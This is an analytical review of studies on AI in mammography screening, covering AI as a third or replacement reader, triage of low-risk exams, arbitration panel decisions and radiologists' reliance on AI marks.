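In 2023, Ng and colleagues reported on a Hungarian service that had added AI to ordinary double reading. When the AI flagged an exam that both radiologists had passed, one radiologist reviewed it separately, without a consensus meeting, and decided whether to recall the woman. This raised cancer detection by 7%, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study from a German screening unit. The German unit sent such exams to the full consensus meeting instead.

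The German study included 15,356 women at six sites between August 2023 and February 2024. Two of ten radiologists read each exam without seeing the AI's result. If either reader flagged an exam, or it had the top Transpara score, it went to both readers and the programme director, who could then see the AI's result. The table also gives the researchers' estimate of the results if AI had replaced one of the readers.

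| Measure | Two readers | Two readers plus AI | One reader plus AI (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams sent to consensus | 1,403 | 2,264 | 1,848 |
| Women recalled | 689 (4.5%) | 838 (5.5%) | 704 (4.6%) |
| Cancers detected | 105 | 115 | 110 |
| PPV | 15.2% | 13.7% | 15.6% |

The AI added 861 exams to the consensus meetings, an increase of 61%. The German panels recalled 149 of these women and found ten cancers, a recall rate of 17% and a PPV of 7%. In ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm panels recalled fewer than 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, with a PPV of 22%. The German panels therefore recalled almost four times as large a share of women but found only slightly more cancers, about 12 per 1,000 such exams compared with ten in Stockholm.

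This makes it somewhat more likely that the Stockholm panels were filtering the AI's flags well, and less likely that they were missing many cancers because they distrusted the AI. The comparison is rough because the programmes used different AI products and ten cancers are very few. German panels also recall more women in general. They recalled 49% of the women at least one radiologist had flagged, compared with 35% in Stockholm. Even allowing for that, the German panels were more receptive to the AI's flags, possibly because the director had not already judged the exam normal.

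The AI and the radiologists tended to miss different cancers. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a usually slow-growing type. Four were purely lobular cancers, which often show up as a subtle distortion instead of a distinct lump. The AI flagged 13 of the 14 purely lobular cancers in the study, and the average reader flagged seven. But the AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of the aggressive triple-negative type. It gave one of those 13 exams the top score because of something in the other breast.

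A radiologist at the meeting therefore has good reason to take an AI flag on a faint distortion seriously, but a low score is not a good reason to drop a colleague's concern about a mass.

### Replacing a reader, and the time it saves

After ScreenTrustCAD, Capio Sankt Göran in Stockholm replaced one of its two readers with AI in routine screening. By early December 2026, the hospital had apparently published no recall or arbitration figures from routine use. Nordic Life Science reported early in 2026 that several Swedish regions had introduced AI-supported mammography, which could mean either triage or reader replacement.

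The German estimate is one of the few based on recent, live consensus decisions. Replacing a reader with AI would have led to 32% more consensus discussions, 2% more recalls and about five more cancers found. As in ScreenTrustCAD, though, the panels knew the opinions of two colleagues rather than one.

Hovda and colleagues estimate that Norwegian radiologists spend the equivalent of 6.5 full-time years annually on reading screening exams, 2.9 on consensus and 6.2 on assessing recalled women. Replacing one reader with AI would save about 3.3 years. If consensus and recalls rose by the percentages in the German estimate, the extra work would take up about 1.1 of those years, leaving a saving of 2.2, or 3% of all radiologists' time at the breast centres. By the same calculation, adding AI as a third reader would require about 3.1 more years of radiologists' time.

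Recalls matter most in this calculation. An increase of one percentage point in Norway's recall rate adds about two years of work, so the time saved by replacing a reader would disappear if the rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.8%, even with no additional consensus discussions. A smaller rise could be enough, since Hovda and colleagues allowed more time for each reading than the screening database recorded. They suggest that the main benefit of AI might turn out to be higher sensitivity, which would be a different reason for adopting it from the shortage of radiologists.

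### AI marks for every reader in Córdoba

In the screening programme in Córdoba, southern Spain, two radiologists read each exam independently. If either wants to recall the woman, the programme does so without arbitration. From March 2021, both could see the AI's marks while they read. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) compared the first year with AI to the year before. Each group had 11,998 women, and more than half of them had tomosynthesis instead of an ordinary mammogram.

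The recall rate rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, and detection from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women. That meant 84 more recalls and 38 more cancers detected. The PPV rose from 10.6% to 14.6%. Unlike in Denmark, the share of in situ cancers stayed at about 26%.

This would be a very good trade-off if AI caused all of it, but the 55% increase in detection is almost twice the increase in MASAI, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 5.4 additional cancers per 1,000. The year without AI began on 15 March 2020, a day after Spain declared a state of emergency over covid-19. The programme had 16,555 eligible women in that year's data and only 12,011 in the next, so screening conditions had clearly changed. Elías-Cabot and colleagues matched the two groups by age, breast density and type of image, but not by time since the last screening. If more women in the second year had postponed an appointment, some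 of the additional cancers would have been detectable without AI.

The same ten radiologists read in both years, which removes one common source of error, but the study can't show how they used the marks. Both readers saw the same marks, so a misleading mark could influence both of them, and both could miss an unmarked cancer. This makes double reading less of a safeguard. Without arbitration, nobody reviews a recall that results from one reader accepting a false mark.

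### No human reader for low scores

The same group then tested a design in which nobody reads the exams that AI rates as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The study, known as AITIC and published in March 2026, compared this design with ordinary double reading in 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Allegretto reports the results in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

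The strategy reduced radiologists' reading workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The researchers report that the increase in detection, about 31 cancers, was highly significant, but it would not be statistically significant between two separate groups of this size. They therefore presumably applied both strategies to the same women. If so, differences between periods can't explain the result, although they might explain the earlier study's.

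Under the AI strategy, radiologists still read about a third of exams, and all the recalls came from these. They recalled about one in seven of these women and found a cancer in about one exam in 50. Under ordinary double reading, they recalled about one woman in 21 and found a cancer in about one exam in 160.

AITIC tested in practice an arrangement that the PRAIM researchers could only model. Detection rose by about as much as in their model, but recalls rose by 15% instead of falling by 15%. The radiologists may have become quicker to recall women once AI had removed the easy exams, or the marks may have prompted the additional recalls. If Córdoba still had no arbitration, more of the additional recalls would also have gone ahead. German consensus conferences would probably have stopped some.

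With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and recalls by 1.3 percentage points, while both stayed about the same with tomosynthesis. The earlier Córdoba study, which used the same AI product in the same programme, had found the larger gain with tomosynthesis. The two results do not strictly conflict, because the later study put AI in a different position in the workflow, but the disagreement is another reason not to rely much on the earlier before-and-after figures.

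### Comparing positions across 13 studies

Sossavi and colleagues pooled the 13 studies in their review by AI's position and estimated 11% fewer recalls for triage and 12% more for reader replacement. This apparent advantage for triage is much less clear in the results of the individual studies, calculated here from the review's recall counts.

| Group in the review | Programme | Type of study | How AI was used | Change in recalls |
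|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | MASAI, Sweden | Randomised trial | One reader for low scores, two for high | +5% |
| Triage | Malmö, Sweden | Simulation | AI clears low scores | −22% |
| Triage | Capital Region, Denmark | Simulation | AI clears low scores and recalls the highest | −19% |
| Triage | Eight German units | Simulation | AI clears low scores and recalls the highest | −8% |
| Triage | One US centre | Simulation | AI clears low scores | −10% |
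| Reader replacement | Munich, Germany | Simulation | Recall if reader or AI flags | +90% |
| Reader replacement | Southern Denmark | Simulation | Arbitration, lower threshold | +25% |
| Reader replacement | UK and Hungary | Simulation | Arbitration | 0% |
| Reader replacement | Stockholm, Sweden | Prospective study | Arbitration | −4% |
| Reader replacement | Western Australia | Simulation | Arbitration | −7% |
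| Reader replacement | Turkey | Simulation | Second reader checks flags | −7% |
| Concurrent aid | Córdoba, Spain | Before and after | Marks visible to both readers | +13% |
| Concurrent aid | Three US centres | Before and after | Marks visible to one reader | −1% |

All the reductions in recalls in the triage group come from simulations in which nobody reads the low-scoring exams. Recalls from those exams disappear automatically, and the remaining readers cannot react to the change. In MASAI, the only study in the group in which a person read every exam, recalls rose slightly. The Danish programme also kept a human reader for every exam, but its results appeared after the review's search ended in January 2024. AITIC, the live version of what most of these simulations modelled, came later still.

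The 12% increase in recalls for reader replacement depends just as heavily on one study, the Munich simulation without arbitration. In a simple average of the other five studies, recalls almost don't change. One of those five is the simulation by Elhakim and colleagues from Southern Denmark, for which the review used the lower of the two thresholds. With the higher threshold, recalls across the five would fall by about 4% on average.

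That choice of threshold, in a single programme with AI in one position, changed recalls by about as much as the gap between the pooled estimates for triage and reader replacement. The review's measure of inconsistency for reader replacement was above 99%, so almost none of the variation between studies appears to be due to chance. Much of it comes from thresholds and arbitration rules, so the pooled figures provide little evidence about the effect of position itself.

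Concurrent aid is even harder to judge. Two before-and-after studies give pooled estimates of 31% more cancers detected and 3% fewer recalls, but both estimates have wide uncertainty ranges that include no change. One study took place in the United States, where recall rates are much higher, and its radiologists recalled nearly 12% of women with or without AI.

The workload results are somewhat more consistent. Replacing a reader with AI halves the initial readings but usually leads to more arbitration. In the Australian simulation, arbitrations rose by 305% at one threshold and 113% at a stricter one. Sossavi and colleagues list a 21% fall in arbitration for Stockholm, but the study itself found a 21% rise. They also write that AI cut the median reading time in PRAIM from 67 to 39 seconds. Those were the mean times for exams without a normal tag (67 seconds) and with one (39 seconds). All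 of these exams were read with AI, so the difference is not evidence that AI made radiologists faster.

Comparing several positions within one programme isolates the effect of position better. Sossavi and colleagues describe a later Danish simulation that compared three strategies in this way. Only triage consistently maintained or improved detection while reducing both readings and arbitrations. This is better evidence for triage than the pooled estimates, but it is still a simulation. In Córdoba, where radiologists actually read the mammograms AI had left for them, they recalled more women than under ordinary double reading.

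## Experiments on second opinions and arbitration

Most studies of replacing a reader with AI are simulations on old exams. In these simulations, an exam should go to arbitration when the AI and the remaining reader disagree. But many of those exams were never arbitrated, because the two human readers had agreed. Researchers have to fill in the missing decision, and their method largely determines whether AI appears to find more cancers.

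### What simulations assume about arbitrators

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated replacing the second reader with AI on 275,900 exams from three centres in England and one in Hungary. They combined the AI's result with the original first reader's opinion. When the two disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitration decision if there was one, and otherwise the original second reader's opinion. In effect, this assumed that people would decide as they had without AI.

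Under this rule, an AI flag can never lead to a recall if both readers had passed the exam. Nobody arbitrated these exams, so the second reader's decision to pass them stands. The AI flagged 111 of the 373 interval cancers, compared with 26 for the first reader, but the simulated programme recalled only 27 of those 111 women. Sharma and colleagues point out that a real programme might therefore find more cancers than their simulation did. It might also recall more women. At the English centres, the AI flagged about one healthy woman in ten, and the recall rate stayed at 3.8% partly because the rule dismissed every flag that neither reader shared.

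The workload estimate is more useful because it depends on how often arbitrators have to decide and not on what they decide. Arbitrations rose from 3.3% of exams with two readers to 12.3% with one reader and AI. If an arbitration takes as long as an ordinary reading, AI would reduce the total work by 44.8%. If it takes four times as long, the reduction would be 30.0%. For 1,000 exams, the second assumption gives a workload equal to 2,132 readings with two readers (2,000 readings, plus 33 arbitrations counted four times) and 1,492 with one reader and AI (1,000 readings, plus 123 arbitrations counted four times).

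Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a simulation on 249,402 exams from Southern Denmark. Where no original arbitration existed, they simulated a decision with the same accuracy as the region's real arbitrators, so an exam flagged only by the AI could lead to a recall. But this method assumes that arbitrators would judge the AI's flags as accurately as their colleagues' flags, which is doubtful given how differently the ScreenTrustCAD panels treated the two.

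The Danish simulation also compared replacing the first reader with replacing the second, using the same AI and threshold. Replacing the first reader made no clear difference to sensitivity or recalls, but replacing the second lowered sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points, missing about 30 more of the 2,033 cancers. This was because the region's second readers were more experienced and more accurate than its first readers. A programme with a similar arrangement would do better to keep its stronger readers, but the choice would hardly matter where the same people take both roles.

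Arbitrations rose by only 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points in these two scenarios, compared with nine points in the simulation by Sharma and colleagues. The AI's threshold probably explains much of the difference, because Elhakim and colleagues set it so that the AI flagged only as many healthy women as the average first reader did.

In *Simulated arbitration of discordance between radiologists and artificial intelligence interpretation*, Marinovich, Lotter and colleagues (2025) varied the accuracy of simulated arbitrators to find how good they would need to be. Among 108,970 exams from Western Australia, the AI and a radiologist disagreed on 20,120 that nobody had arbitrated. Perfect arbitrators would have raised detection only from 6.97 to 7.30 cancers per 1,000 women. For AI to be very likely to improve detection, arbitrators would have to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers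 in this group, while missing none of the cancers that screening had originally found. If they caught only 80% of the cancers that screening had originally found, they would need to catch 91% of the interval cancers. They would also have to recall no more than about 6.5% of the healthy women to keep the programme's overall recall rate from rising.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a Google AI system as the second reader for 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. They counted a cancer as detected if the exam reached arbitration or further tests, in effect making the most favourable assumption, that arbitrators never dismiss a cancer. Detection rose by 17.7% when every flag went to arbitration and by 20.2% when only disagreements did.

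### New panels for old exams

Warren, Venton and colleagues tested that assumption at two of the five services by having people do the arbitration. Their NHS study used old exams, most from 2016, from 45,602 women and compared two arms with the same women in each. The human arm used the opinions of the two original readers, and the AI arm replaced the second reader's opinion with the result from Google's AI. In both arms, every exam that needed arbitration under the centre's own rule went to a new panel. There were 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, and a woman could have one in each.

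The arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers with an average of 13.5 years' experience. Only one had used AI before. They watched a ten-minute video about the software and reviewed 100 training exams that showed the AI's result and whether the woman had cancer. They then worked outside normal hours, in pairs with whichever colleague was free, ten exams at a time.

Each pair looked at the current images and any from the previous screening round. In the AI arm, they then saw the AI's marks and the first reader's notes at the same time. The AI drew boxes around suspicious areas but gave no score or explanation. The pair agreed on a decision and, if they recalled the woman, marked the area that concerned them.

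This setting was artificial because the arbitrators knew their decisions would not affect any patient. But unlike in ScreenTrustCAD, panels in the AI arm knew the opinion of only one colleague, as they would if AI replaced a reader. Google made the software and employs several of the study's authors, but public research money paid for the study.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The study therefore met its goal of showing that AI was at most five percentage points worse on either measure. The cancer detection rate was 7.8 per 1,000 women in the AI arm and 7.6 in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Kelly and colleagues had estimated a gain of 18% to 20% before arbitration, but almost none of it remained afterward.

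### Why arbitration rose so unevenly

Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at the centre that arbitrated every flag (from 2,558 to 3,125). Part of the gap in percentages is due to the first centre's smaller starting total, but that centre also had more than twice as many extra arbitrations (1,267 compared with 567).

The published accuracy figures allow a rough estimate of why there were 1,267 extra arbitrations. In the human arm at the first centre, about 1,640 exams had at least one flag. Both readers had flagged about 750 of these, and the rule sent those women straight to further tests. With AI, about 2,520 exams had at least one flag, but the reader and the AI both flagged only about 360. So about 880 of the extra arbitrations arose because more exams had a flag, and about 390 because the AI flagged the same exams as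 the first reader less often than a second human reader had.

At the second centre, only the number of flagged exams matters, and it rose less because the AI replaced second readers who already flagged many women.

The rule may also explain why the recall rate fell at the first centre, from 4.3% to 3.7%, but not at the second, where it was 4.1% without AI and 4.2% with it. With AI, fewer women bypassed the panel at the first centre, so arbitrators had more chances to clear healthy women. Some of the fall may therefore come from the additional arbitration rather than the AI. With two human readers, the centre could perhaps achieve the same reduction by arbitrating every flag, but this would take more staff time.

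Two services with the same arbitration rule can have very different arbitration workloads. Among the five services in the study by Kelly and colleagues, the three that arbitrated only disagreements sent between 2.7% and 3.9% of exams to arbitration. The two that arbitrated every flag sent 5.6% and 12.1%. The difference between those two presumably reflects how readily their readers flag exams.

The AI's threshold can also change the workload unexpectedly. Kelly and colleagues ran the software on new exams at the same two London services in late 2023 and early 2024, without showing readers the results. They had set the thresholds using exams from years earlier. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%.

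Kelly and colleagues suspect that newer mammography machines contributed to the problem, along with changes in how readers worked and which women attended. If the AI had been in use, arbitrators would have faced many more exams than planned until someone corrected the threshold. They might also have learned to dismiss the AI's opinion more quickly after a sudden rise in false flags.

### How much time AI saves after arbitration

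Warren and colleagues report time savings of 36% and 44% for the two centres, but these figures appear to leave out the arbitration the centres were already doing.

At the first centre, AI removed 23,019 readings and added 1,267 arbitrations, equivalent to 6,335 readings at five readings each. The net saving is 16,684 readings, or 36% of the 46,038 readings by the two original readers. But the centre also did 891 arbitrations without AI, equivalent to another 4,455 readings. Including them raises the original workload to 50,493 readings and lowers the saving to 33%. The same calculation at the second centre lowers the saving from 44% to 34%, a larger correction because that centre already arbitrated so many exams.

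AI would therefore save about a third of the time at both centres, despite the very different increases in arbitration. Kelly and colleagues' own estimate included existing arbitrations and the exams that the AI could not process, which two people would still have to read. They calculated a saving of 32% across the five services.

All of these estimates assume that one arbitration takes as long as five readings. According to Kelly and colleagues, this ratio comes from a British study published in 2005, in which an arbitration reading took 132 seconds on average and a single reading took 25. If two people on a panel each spend that long, one arbitration takes as much reader time as about ten readings, and the saving would fall to about 19% at the first centre and 24% at the second. Panels may also need more time for an AI flag, which comes without an explanation. A programme should time its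 own arbitrations before planning around a one-third saving.

### How panels removed the AI's advantage

Women in the study had 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include interval cancers and most cancers found at the next screening round. The table shows how many women with cancer had a flag before arbitration and how many the programme would have recalled afterwards. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

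| When the cancer came to light | Women | Human arm, flagged | Human arm, recalled | AI arm, flagged | AI arm, recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| All cancers | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the human arm, but arbitration reduced the difference to nine. In the AI arm, sensitivity fell from 32.4% to 8.8% for interval cancers and from 34.0% to 8.1% for next-round cancers. These figures include flags by the first reader as well as the AI. Panels also dismissed many such cancers in the human arm, where sensitivity fell from 15.4% to 5.9% for interval cancers and from 12.8% to 5.5% for next-round cancers.

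In the AI arm, 12 of the 44 women with a flagged interval cancer (27%) were recalled, well below the 63% that arbitrators would have needed in the Australian simulation. This comparison is rough, because Australia screens women more often and the simulation used a different AI, but it suggests that replacing a reader with AI would find cancers earlier only if arbitration were much better than it was in these panels.

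The researchers were right to arbitrate those exams again instead of using the original decisions, because the new panels in the human arm dismissed 26 cancers that the original screening had found. If the researchers had compared the AI arm with the historical results, they might have blamed the AI for a loss of about that size that probably came from the experimental conditions or ordinary variation between panels.

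### The 93 overruled flags

Of the 93 women with cancer whose AI flags the panels overruled, 13 had cancers that the original screening had found, and 80 had interval or next-round cancers. The AI had flagged about 105 interval and next-round cancers, so panels overruled 76% of them. On healthy women, they overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 flags, or 74%. The two shares are almost the same, so panels were hardly better than chance at separating these cancers from the AI's false alarms. But they overruled only about 4% of the AI's flags on cancers that the original screening had found, so arbitrators were clearly willing to accept an AI flag when the cancer was reasonably visible.

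The AI's marks often gave them little help. Experts had recorded the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women.

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| Only the cancer | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not the cancer | 36 |

These exams averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all exams of women with cancer and 0.12 for exams of healthy women. A panel that saw two or three boxes and could rule out the first might have taken the others less seriously. The misplaced marks are also typical of how the software performs on cancers that are hard to see. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, it marked the right spot for only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged and 53% of the next-round cancers.

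Earlier mammograms were another reason for dismissing flags. They were available for 75% of the 93 women, compared with 51% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. The arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases that had them, modestly more than the 60% for all AI-arm arbitrations with earlier images. The AI did not use earlier images, and the arbitrators may have known this. An area that has not changed is usually harmless, though a slow-growing cancer can also look unchanged.

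The arbitrators were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 exams, compared with 48% of all AI-arm arbitrations. This is weak evidence of distrust, because each pair had just decided that the AI was wrong. Their answers in a survey after the study are more informative. Of 21 respondents, 15 "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many harmless calcium deposits, and 12 said it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

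### Under-reliance or reasonable doubt

All 93 decisions were strictly under-reliance, but overruling the AI was reasonable in the 36 exams where it had marked only the wrong place. Further tests might still have found some of these cancers, partly by luck, because they can cover more than the marked area.

The 24 exams in which the AI marked the cancer and nothing else are the most likely to be real mistakes by the panels, but hindsight makes even these decisions look easier than they were. The experts who recorded the true locations knew about the later diagnosis, and for interval and next-round cancers they marked where the cancer would have been on the older image. An arbitrator without that knowledge might have seen only normal tissue.

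If the panels had accepted every AI flag they overruled, they would have recalled 2,400 more women, 93 of whom had cancer, and the recall rate would have risen from 3.9% to about 9%. They would have made about 26 additional recalls per cancer, or 50 if we count only the 48 women for whom the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly. In the AI arm, the panels actually found one cancer for every five women they recalled.

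In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a company article about the research, Xi and Golden (2026) describe the overruled flags as mistakes by the panels. They call for work on experts' trust in the AI and on its explanations. Better explanations seem worth having, but more trust alone would probably do harm. If panels accepted more of the AI's flags without getting better at telling which were right, nearly all of the additional recalls would be of healthy women.

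Warren and colleagues suggest changes that could help arbitrators distinguish flagged women who have cancer from those who don't. The software could show the type of abnormality and a confidence level, use earlier mammograms, and produce fewer false marks. Arbitrators could also learn from feedback on which flagged women turned out to have cancer. A screening programme could test these changes by checking whether panels start to overrule the AI less often for women with cancer than for healthy women.

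The evidence favours reasonable doubt as the main explanation, but it cannot exclude distrust. The arbitrators always knew which marks came from the AI, so it is unclear whether they would have given the same mark more attention if a colleague had made it. An experiment in Strasbourg tested this by hiding the source of some marks.

### Hiding whether AI or a person read first

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) used the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Sossavi also led the separate systematic review of AI's positions in screening. Five radiologists and an AI system, Breast-SlimView, each read the exams first and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then acted as second readers. They could accept or dismiss the marks or add their own, and their decision was final.

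For each second reader, the researchers used marks from the AI for a random half of the women and marks from a radiologist for the other half. Separately, they told the reader the source of the marks for a random half of the women. All marks looked the same, so their appearance did not reveal who had made them. Each second reader judged both breasts of all 220 women, for a total of 1,760 readings.

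| Who read first | Sensitivity before second reader | Specificity before second reader | Sensitivity of final decision | Specificity of final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 83.6% | 71.5% | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3% | 84.5% | 90.7% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's accuracy, but according to the main text these are the results after a second reader checked its work. The AI alone flagged far more healthy women than the abstract implies. Second readers removed many of its false flags, but the final decision was still correct less often when the AI had read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0%).

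Sossavi and colleagues analysed this result in two ways. The total effect measures how putting AI first changes the final decision, through both the AI's own accuracy and the second reader's response to it. With AI first, the odds of a correct final decision were 0.75 times those with a radiologist first. The controlled direct effect isolates the second reader's response by comparing cases in which the first opinion was equally right or equally wrong. On this measure, putting AI first raised the odds to about 2.1 times those with a radiologist first.

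An invented example shows how second readers can correct a larger share of the AI's errors than of a radiologist's, yet make worse final decisions when the AI reads first. Suppose that in 1,000 readings each, the AI makes 250 errors and a radiologist makes 160, and second readers correct 40% of the AI's errors and 25% of the radiologist's. The final decisions are worse with AI first because 150 of its errors remain, compared with 120 of the radiologist's. The odds of correction are 40 to 60 for the AI and 25 to 75 for the radiologist, which gives an odds ratio of two. But 40% is only 1.6 times 25%, so an odds ratio of two doesn't mean that second readers overturned wrong AI opinions twice as often as wrong human ones.

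The higher odds could also arise without greater suspicion of AI, because the AI's errors may be easier to recognise than a radiologist's. Second readers dismissed 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits and 46% of those on small ones, but only 21% of its false marks on benign masses. A trained radiologist would probably not flag many of the large deposits. The controlled direct effect holds constant whether the first opinion is wrong, but not how obvious the error is.

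The comparison of readings with and without disclosure is cleaner, because the experiment randomized whether the second reader knew who had made the marks. When second readers knew that the AI had read first, they corrected it in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. These figures match 84 and 60 corrections in two groups of 440 readings, so they appear to be shares of all readings, not just those in which the AI had made an error. Second readers seem to have checked the marks more critically when they knew the AI had made them. They had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors beforehand, which could have told them what to look for.

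Sossavi and colleagues contrast this with the usual concern about automation bias. Their experiment cannot rule that bias out, though, because second readers never read an exam without seeing somebody's marks. Some of the false flags they accepted, especially those on masses, could well be errors they would not have made alone.

The sample also makes the correction rates hard to apply to ordinary screening. Almost four in ten women had cancer, so readers had strong reason to look carefully, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. When the researchers adjusted the results to a realistic cancer rate of 0.6%, the recall rate was 20.8% with AI first and 16.8% with a radiologist first, several times higher than in most European programmes. The comparisons between randomised groups are more reliable than these absolute figures, but they come from four second readers at one centre, using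 one AI threshold. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the software.

Second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI. About 184 of the readings with AI first involved a breast with cancer, so these dismissals lowered the final sensitivity by about seven percentage points. Without them, sensitivity would have been about 92%, slightly higher than when a radiologist read first. Most of the dismissed cancers appeared as small masses or subtle differences between the breasts, similar to those the London panels found hard to recognise.

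Seven of the 13 dismissals occurred when second readers knew the source of the marks, and six when they did not. If the readers had dismissed the marks because they distrusted AI, most of the dismissals would probably have occurred when they knew the source. The nearly even split fits better with marks that were hard to interpret, though 13 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect of distrust.

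## Experiments with AI marks on the screen

Software marked mammograms long before the AI products in the London and Strasbourg experiments. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots for a radiologist to check. Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare's screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 US exams read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity hardly differed. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view of its benefit, CAD would produce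 2,000 to 4,000 false marks for each additional cancer found, or two to four per exam. They also cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Current AI makes far fewer false marks (Google's system averaged 0.12 per healthy woman in the London experiment), but it still leaves some cancers unmarked.

### Where radiologists look

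In July 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, reported an experiment with 12 radiologists from ten institutions, who had between four and 32 years' experience. They read the mammograms of 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, both without AI and with Transpara 2.1.0, which scores suspicious areas from 1 to 100. A camera in front of the screen tracked where the radiologists were looking by recording infrared light reflected from their eyes.

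| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | No |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| Reading time per exam | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

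The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a reader rates a random exam with cancer as more suspicious than a random exam without it. Readers would have ranked such a pair wrongly 7% of the time without AI and 3% with it. The evidence that AI changed their recall decisions is weaker. They recalled women with cancer in 785 of 900 readings with AI and 735 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

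A part of the breast counts as looked at if it lies within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, a point where the gaze pauses. On a screen 60 centimetres away, that is a circle with a radius of about 2.6 centimetres. By this measure, radiologists looked directly at only about a ninth of the breast even without AI.

Gommers and colleagues interpret the results as a sign that radiologists searched more efficiently with AI. In about the same time, the radiologists gave more attention to the lesion and less to the rest of the breast, and they judged the exams better. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists about clearly normal exams, while high scores prompted them to look again more carefully.

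The marks may have helped radiologists judge suspicious areas more than find them. With the marks, radiologists looked at the lesion for longer, but their eyes didn't reach it any sooner. One would expect them to reach it sooner if AI had mainly drawn their attention to lesions they would have overlooked. Radiologists could still have noticed a few cancers only because of a mark, without this showing in the average.

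Alternatively, the radiologists may have searched less completely in an experiment that was unlikely to expose any resulting mistakes. They looked at about 14% less of the breast with AI. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School wrote in an editorial that the AI alone had outperformed the radiologists working with it. At a suitable threshold, it could have flagged every cancer while clearing half of the healthy women. Wolfe concluded that the readers could have trusted the AI more in this situation. But when an AI is this accurate, readers who rely on it will do better whether or not they still check the rest of the breast.

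Cancers that the AI fails to mark would help tell the two explanations apart. If radiologists search more efficiently with AI, they should find as many of these cancers as they do without it. If they search less completely, they should find fewer, and the eye-tracker should show that they never looked at many of the ones they missed. Cases in which a woman has two cancers and the AI marks only one would be another good test.

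### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham designed around the AI's mistakes. Ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 exams without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same exams with AI from Lunit, the company whose software ScreenTrustCAD used. The software marked every area that scored at least 10 out of 100.

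Forty of the women had cancer, and the AI failed to mark it in 14 of them. It also put false marks on the exams of 14 of the 20 healthy women. The researchers had deliberately included many of the AI's errors, so it was wrong on almost half of the exams.

For the 14 unmarked cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI (ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). This is strong evidence of automation bias, since the same readers had previously judged many of the same exams correctly.

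False marks had the opposite effect. For the 14 healthy women with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so a typical reader cleared five or six of them instead of three. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did when AI displayed three false marks.

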